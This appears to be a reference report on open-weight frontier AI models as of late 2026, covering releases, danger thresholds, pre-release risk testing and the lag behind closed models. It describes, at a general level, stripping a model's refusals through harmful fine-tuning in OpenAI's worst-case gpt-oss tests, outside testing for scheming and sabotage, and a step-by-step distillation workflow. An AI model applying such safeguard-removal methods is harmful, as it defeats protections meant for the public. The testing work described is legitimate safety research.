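# Open-weight frontier AI models and the threshold of national or global danger

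## What open-weight models are and who releases them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. As of December 2026, most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the strongest of them score not far below the models that American companies sell only as a service. These models write software, work through long computer tasks with little supervision and answer graduate-level science questions. Such skills are also useful to people who want to break into a power company's network or grow a pathogen, and a developer who learns after release that a model helps with either cannot recall the copies. Governments and the companies themselves are therefore arguing over how capable a model can get before it is too dangerous to publish.

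### Weights, training and running

A language model is a very long list of numbers and a short program that does arithmetic on them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the model produces in response to an input.

The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The developer's computers feed in a stretch of text, have the model guess the next token (a word or a piece of one), measure how wrong the guess was, and change the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, typically using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In later rounds, the developer rewards the model for solving problems, following instructions and refusing certain requests.

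Running the model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. The program turns a request into numbers, passes them through the model's layers, calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process with that token added. This takes far less hardware than training. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of a very expensive training run and pays only to run the model.

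Using an open-weight model can still be costly. Most of the large ones have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them work on any one token. Amazon's Ergo has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. The total number of parameters (1.1 trillion for Ergo) determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active for each token (55 billion) roughly determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

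Most amateurs' computers have too little memory to run the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits still leaves about 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for a single machine with consumer graphics cards, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out. Ergo in its most compressed form needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips.

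Hardware is much less of a barrier for smaller models. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B can run on a well-equipped laptop. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps running notes on model releases, reported in August that Qwen had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. A DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters scored one point higher. People without suitable hardware can pay a company to run a model for them. On the day Moonshot published the weights of its earlier Kimi K3, Willison found seven companies already offering the model through one online marketplace.

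### Open weights, open source and closed models

A closed model, such as Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, stays on computers that its developer controls. Users send requests to those computers and get answers back, and the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. Anthropic did so after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts that case with open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware out of the developer's sight.

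"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though journalists and companies often use it for anything downloadable. Anyone can inspect, change and redistribute the code of open-source software. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and either the training data or a thorough account of it, which almost nobody publishes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. There are exceptions outside that sample, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and code together. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs the human-centred AI institute, says of weights-only release, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." Without the training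 data, outsiders can test a finished model for safety but cannot check what it learned from.

Licences add to the confusion over terminology. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as open source under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Willison read the terms and found that Moonshot had dropped that label. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must now sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. DeepSeek uses the plain MIT licence, Alibaba wrote its own for its largest model, and Meta attaches limited commercial terms. These differences matter a good deal to businesses but would not slow down anybody planning a crime.

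Two common ways to build on somebody else's model are fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour. It requires access to the weights, or a developer who offers it as a service. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so a company can distil a closed model without access to its weights.

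### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta started the current wave of open-weight releases in February 2023 with Llama. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked to the public within about a week. That July, Meta published Llama 2 and allowed most commercial uses as well. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on China's open models by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama.

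That dependence did not last. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its ability and low cost alarmed investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that R1 appealed to users because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, though not the best at everything.

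Other Chinese firms followed, partly to win developers and credibility abroad. Baidu, whose chief executive had prominently defended closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025. By September, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). These models did not restore an American lead. On 4 December 2025, Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare models' answers, ranked 22 releases from five Chinese labs above gpt-oss-120b.

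In 2026 the Chinese labs began to publish models of a size they had previously kept private or not built. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. Some news reports put its active parameters at about 50 billion, but Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion. Alibaba had for years published its mid-sized Qwen models but kept the largest, the "Max" line, closed. That changed on 13 August, when it published the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. In September DeepSeek (2026) introduced a smaller model, the 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash, which outperformed the company's much larger V4-Pro.

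Moonshot then put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had left cybersecurity data out of the training to limit misuse. K3.1 Pro is arguably the best open model at the moment. It ranks first among open models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, though it ranks thirteenth when closed models are included.

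American companies have returned to open weights over the same months. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, and AWS's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026) announced it for Amazon's cloud customers the same day. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also released its first model, Inkling, with open weights. Inkling trailed the top Chinese open models, and the lab reportedly trained it partly on the outputs of an older Kimi model, so distillation also runs from Chinese models to American ones. Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes, and the far larger Muse Spark Open in October. Amazon ranks its Ergo, the newest of these models, first among American open models on all seven coding tests it ran, but Kimi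 K3.1 Pro beats it on three of those reported.

The table lists the leading models whose weights are available to download.

| Model | Developer, country | Parameters: total / active | Weights published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 4 November 2026 | Metro Libre |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 27 July 2026 | Willison; *Kimi K3* |
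| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba, China | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | 13 August 2026 | 华尔街见闻 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | About the start of December 2026 | Mint |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 816 billion / 42 billion | 15 October 2026 | Meta |
| Hy4 Preview | Tencent, China | 770 billion / 49 billion | 29 August 2026 | Willison |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion / 40 billion | 16 June 2026 | Willison |
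| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion / 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | September 2026, updated in October | DeepSeek |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 550 billion / 55 billion | June 2026 | AWS |

Companies do not always release the weights of the models they sell access to. DeepSeek has released the weights of V4.1 Flash, but was still preparing a Pro version when it announced Flash. Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 and, in late November, GLM-5.4. Willison records a weights release for GLM-5.2 but none for GLM-5.3, and Z.ai is withholding the GLM-5.4 weights until it finishes what it calls safety hardening. Willison had the hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 describe a picture, but Qwen tags the downloadable version as a text model, so the public files may lack the part that handles images.

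### How widely people use them

Nobody has a full count of how much open-weight models are used, because anyone can download one and run it privately without reporting it. The most widely cited figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. In the week to 3 December 2026, Chinese labs' models generated 73% of the tokens there and American labs' models 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays a report by CNBC. These shares measure the volume of text, so one coding agent running overnight counts for more than many people asking short questions. They also group models by the lab's nationality, whether or not the weights are open. Mozilla's analysts found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, seven of them Chinese.

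However, American models accounted for 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Both numbers can be right, because developers who pay by the token have good reason to choose cheap Chinese models, while most people who install a chat app probably want ChatGPT or one of its closed rivals. Neither number is a good measure of danger, since one capable person with one copy of a model might be enough to cause serious harm.

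### National and global danger

In this report, "national danger" means harm that one country's government must treat as an emergency, such as a cyberattack that disables much of the electricity grid. "Global danger" means harm that crosses borders and that no single state can contain, such as an engineered pandemic. Much serious harm falls short of both, such as a gang using a model to extort money from one hospital. The boundary between national and global danger is not fixed, since malware written to cripple one country's ports could spread to ports in other countries.

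Companies define dangerous risks differently, and often don't define them by the scale of the harm. Meta tested Muse Spark Open for "the most severe risks" under its own framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release, but did not give those thresholds in its announcement. Z.ai promised "necessary safety hardening" for GLM-5.4 without naming a particular harm. In July, more than 70 companies signed a letter against banning open weights. They accepted that such models carry "real and distinct risks", which could mean anything from fraud to a pandemic.

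## How a danger threshold is defined and tested before release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can assess how much danger the release would add, or how dangerous the model is regardless of what people can already download. The two assessments can differ greatly. If a nearly identical model has been on Hugging Face for a month, publishing another adds almost no danger, even if both could help somebody grow a pathogen.

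### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds compared with keeping the weights private, given what other models and tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which experts from 30 countries contributed, recorded a broad consensus for judging open releases by marginal risk. Judging by absolute risk means setting a fixed limit, such as a level of help with weapons that no public model should give, and holding every model to it regardless of what competitors have published.

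There is a good case for the marginal approach. Withholding a model that adds no danger deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool without protecting anyone. Anthropic now makes a related argument about its own closed models. Early versions of its safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

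The marginal test can let the total risk exceed an acceptable level when many developers apply it one after another. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1%, and a government would refuse to accept more than 2%. Every developer publishes only if the release raises the existing chance by no more than a tenth. If each release adds the full tenth, the first takes the chance from 1% to 1.1%, and the second takes it to 1.21%. After seven releases the chance is 1.95%. The eighth takes it to 2.14%, which is over the government's limit, even though every release passed the developers' test. After 24 releases the chance is 9.8%.

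These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such a chance to a tenth of a percentage point, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that small increases can compound into a large total even when each release looks acceptable by itself. The problem is worse when two companies finish similar models in the same month, because each can point out that the other is about to publish and then estimate its own marginal risk as near zero.

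One remedy is for developers to use a fixed baseline, comparing each new model with the tools of a particular past year instead of the latest releases. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written something like this into their policies on biological weapons.

### Thresholds on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. According to the wording quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. That baseline is from the year before ChatGPT was released, so new chatbots do not raise it.

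For cyberattacks, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The next level is Critical, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as the ability to find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High.

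A model crosses Anthropic's equivalent threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to recruit. For this threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the point of comparison. Anthropic's table also has rows for misaligned AI systems and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, which is strange because Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 over its cybersecurity capabilities.

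This wording leaves a lot to judgement. "Significantly" and "meaningful" could cover a small improvement in an amateur's odds or a very large one, and neither company attaches a probability or a number of deaths to its weapons thresholds. (China's export rules do contain numerical thresholds, and some biosecurity researchers estimate expected deaths; later sections cover both.) Much of Anthropic's plan for models that cross the weapons thresholds also depends on Anthropic hosting them, because it relies on classifiers that screen requests, extra access for trusted users, and monitoring for new ways around the safeguards.

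*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for developers who give up that control. The document, produced jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, appeared in November. It takes its "red lines" and "yellow lines" from a framework that Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab published in July. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattack and biological threats, and yellow lines are early warnings that should prompt stronger precautions.

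Tse and colleagues assess an open model on four dimensions. Suppose the model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. The deployment environment is where the model runs and who monitors it, and an open model may run on a rented server that nobody monitors. The threat source is whoever might misuse the model, from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses the model's refusals) to a group with resources comparable to the developer's. The enabling capability is what those people could get the model to do after modifying it. Societal resilience is how well the hospitals would cope, which depends partly on how fast they install security patches.

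A model crosses the threshold when environment, threat and capability together outpace resilience. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year but acceptable in two years if hospitals improve. This definition seems right in principle but is hard to apply. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" without scores or weightings, and they refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", although every society receives an open-weight model at once.

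The judgement then puts the model in one of three zones: green, yellow or red. Developers can publish a green model's weights if even versions with the safeguards removed would pose a broadly acceptable risk. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, perhaps giving access only to vetted researchers, and suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can do little alone, and limiting the damage falls to hosting platforms and everyone else.

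### The margin of safety for open models

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. Suppose, for example, that experts agree a model becomes seriously dangerous when it scores 80 out of 100 on a hacking test. A company with a closed model that scores 85 might still sell access to it, if its filters and account bans reliably stop attackers. A company publishing weights can't rely on those safeguards. If it also allows 10 points for what fine-tuning might add and 5 for error in the test, it should not publish a model that scores 65 or higher.

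The safety margin a developer should allow depends on who will have the weights, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Most people lack the skill to retrain a large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else to use. Mistakes are also more serious because a developer that finds it has underestimated a model can't tighten the filters on copies people have already downloaded, whereas a closed developer can tighten its own the same day.

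Some considerations might justify a narrower margin for a particular model, though none gives the developer a way to correct a bad guess. Defenders can also run and adapt an open model, and Tse and colleagues suggest that this work might let developers raise the thresholds over time. The largest models need so much hardware that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Closed models are also less secure than the comparison implies, since customers can sometimes weaken a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

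### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before August 2025, developers of open models mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what people will do with the weights, because refusals are among the first things an attacker would remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead attacked its own model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it.

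Testing of gpt-oss began with a description of the attacker, a person or group with technical expertise, good training software, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialist data. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss a good deal further.

The team then removed the model's refusals with an extra round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability.

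To make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology, OpenAI trained it to use a web browser while it reasoned and gave it specialist questions to practise on. The model was furthest from expert level at debugging laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, plant errors in published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own and four with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and compared the results with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and a version of o3 that does not refuse requests.

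The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and scored below it on OpenAI's other three tests. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. With refusals removed, the fine-tuned model scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts. It still did worse than experts at debugging procedures.

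For cyberattacks, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. After training, scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tested models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps together. Without hints, every model scored 0% on these. Most of the failures came less from weak hacking skills than from poor time management, misuse of tools and giving up on promising ideas. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but would be practical for someone searching downloaded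 code for flaws.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and released the model. Its reasoning about the added capability is mostly sound. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss adds. However, one result fits poorly with OpenAI's conclusion. Even before the harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, built from procedures that scientists had used but never put online.

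The conclusion applies only to gpt-oss and to August 2025. Much larger and stronger open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, have since been released, and closed models have improved even faster. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. When Wallace and colleagues wrote, every model they had evaluated was clearly below High in cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI was rating its models High and could not rule out Critical for the next one. If a developer now found its open model "no more capable than the leading closed models", that would be far less reassuring than OpenAI's finding was.

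### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab had an easier decision because Inkling was weaker than the best open models already available. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company posted on 31 July 2026, describes three kinds of testing. The company's own staff tested what Inkling and a smaller version knew about weapons and hacking, and whether the models could use that knowledge. They also tried ordinary harmful requests, along with text, image and audio prompts across 17 languages, some of them harmful and some that only looked harmful.

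Four outside organisations also got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for signs of scheming and sabotage. Those testing capabilities found none that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow, and those testing safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

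Finally, the company fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. The copies did no better than comparable open models. This is a milder attack than OpenAI's, which also included training in browsing, biology questions and hacking. Training a model only to comply tests the abilities it already has, not those a determined group could add. The post gives no scores, so outsiders cannot check the comparison with other open models.

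For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in steps:

- A limited group, including people who defend computer systems, gets to send requests to a model that the company hosts. They can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the hosted model, for example to build filters that detect attacks. Vetted safety researchers can examine its internal workings.
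- The public gets monitored access, and the company studies how people try to misuse it.
- The company publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it. It may never do so.

At every step except the last, the company can still revoke users' access. This is an advantage over a single release decision, because the company learns from actual misuse as well as from tests. But monitored users may wait to misuse the model until the monitoring ends. Thinking Machines also leaves open what evidence should justify each step, what should stop the process and how to measure whether defenders are ready, which are most of the questions a threshold is meant to answer.

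Z.ai has tried something similar. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work there, write that security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access began, and that Z.ai released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Willison's notes, however, record no release of those weights.

### How far to trust the tests

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on comparisons with other companies' models, and those companies may have tested very little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, every later model of equal ability passes a test that considers only the risk it adds to those already available. Wallace and colleagues anticipated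 this, warning that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical through small steps.

Even the framework from Concordia and Z.ai is vulnerable to this problem. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter ones for models "well below" it. As the closed frontier rises, a model can be well below it and still be more capable than anything that existed when the companies first wrote their thresholds. The red lines are supposed to catch such a model, but they will only do so if somebody tests for them thoroughly, and the lighter checks make that less likely.

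The companies also decide for themselves whether their risk assessments are adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make that decision. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in it, the board and an independent trust must also approve it, and the company must explain how its models compare with competitors'. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public report. These rules are voluntary, but strict by industry standards. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open did not include its thresholds.

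Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want shared standards under which more capable models face stricter conditions. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that American and British agencies have acknowledged that restricting an open release is among the strongest safeguards, but have not set out a clear procedure for moving from a worrying test result to a restriction.

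Tests can also miss what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues list several ways this could have happened with gpt-oss. Their training sets were small and contained no real examples of unknown software flaws, and they used simple tools, though other researchers have had better results by splitting work among several copies of a model. They also did not try adding back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts (Anthropic 2026). More recently, it has reported that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research is becoming harder and more subjective. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests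 can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task, and a model that answers questions about laboratory work may be less useful to someone doing that work. Wallace and colleagues also used data that a novice would have struggled to assemble. But a developer who withholds a model after overestimating its danger can still release it later.

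Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker in detail before testing, covering skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified the skill and the money. Time may matter more for open weights, because an attacker who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 still has it and can now run it with better software and more practice material than OpenAI's testers had. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially, but nobody is obliged to do so when outsiders make the changes.

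## How far open models trail closed ones, and why

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well on a broad set of AI tests as the best publicly available closed model had done three months earlier. Other measures put this lag at anywhere from two to ten months. A closed model will usually be the first to cross a danger threshold, so the lag is roughly how long governments and companies will have to prepare before anyone can download something equivalent.

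### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and a developer publishing the weights of an open model that matches it. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

Raschka (2026) did this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for major open releases since May 2024, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Among earlier flagship models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days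 behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95.

The 64-day figure is more useful for predicting when open models will first reach a given level, and the 93-day figure for comparing what people can use now. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, so even the 64-day lag was partly due to Moonshot's choice of when to release them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared them using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch measured the time since the leading closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it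 beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous rule. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Mozilla estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It fitted trends to data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But its estimate is close to that of Epoch, which does not campaign for open models.

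Hugging Face gives the lowest range. Its autumn report estimates a lag of two to five months from a composite leaderboard called AI World, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

The highest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks that appears to date from spring 2026. The paper measured the time between a closed model passing a score threshold and an open model passing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. This gave about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen.

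### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests probably explains most of the spread. A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out of its data, and can keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. Epoch accepts that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

The nine-month gap on private tests could be too high for several reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which sometimes run them slightly wrong. OpenAI had access to one of the private tests, FrontierMath. The first model to pass a threshold has often been a bit lucky, and closed models have more chances to be lucky because most benchmarks test more of them. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between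 five months and nine.

Composite scores also hide large differences between skills. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, a margin at which the stronger model normally wins about 63% of comparisons. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open models as about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

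Estimates also cover different periods, and researchers disagree about the trend. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, a little lower than its latest figure. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for anything of economic value, despite its matching scores. They say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and computer tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By that standard, open models have gained a lot of ground since early 2025, even if the lag has grown.

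### Chips, copied research and the decision to publish

Open models trail mainly because the companies that publish them have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its much rougher estimate for GPT-5, released five months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. American export controls on advanced chips help maintain the gap, although Chinese labs rent computing power abroad and smugglers bring some chips into China.

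Open models trail by months rather than years, despite a tenfold disadvantage, partly because ideas are much easier to copy than to discover. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to each other, and labs can see from a competitor's success where it is worth spending money. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

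Even a lab that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months of training to copy it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Fable 5.1, so Moonshot had probably started work on it before Fable 5.1 existed. The Chinese labs seem to be following American releases while also developing similar models in parallel, a little later.

A shortage of chips also pushes labs to train more efficiently. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, and a more efficient form of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published both methods, so other labs can use them too, which is why Epoch doubts that such inventions close the gap. A company with ten times the computing power of a rival keeps that advantage if a method halves the computing power everyone needs.

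A lack of chips cannot explain why Ergo is so far behind. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet the best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months. The American companies with the strongest models do not publish their weights. If Google released Gemini 4's weights, the lag would fall to almost nothing, even though no lab would have learned anything new.

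### How distillation works

Distillation is the most contested of the explanations. A lab that wants its own model (the "student") to learn programming from a stronger one (the "teacher") would go through roughly these steps:

1. The lab writes or collects prompts that call for the skill, such as finding the bug in a large program.
2. It sends them to the teacher, usually through the paid connection that software developers use, and saves the answers. For longer jobs it also saves the teacher's commands and their results.
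3. It removes bad answers, for instance by running the code to see if it works. It can also have the teacher grade answers against a checklist.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text, just as in ordinary training.
5. It follows up with reinforcement learning on similar problems.

The original distillation technique, from 2015, trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Closed developers do not reveal these probabilities, so their competitors can only copy the finished text, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Most closed developers also hide the reasoning their models write before answering, which would be more useful for training than the answers. Chinese firms found a way to obtain that reasoning, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American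 AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to close the loophole since discovering it in August.

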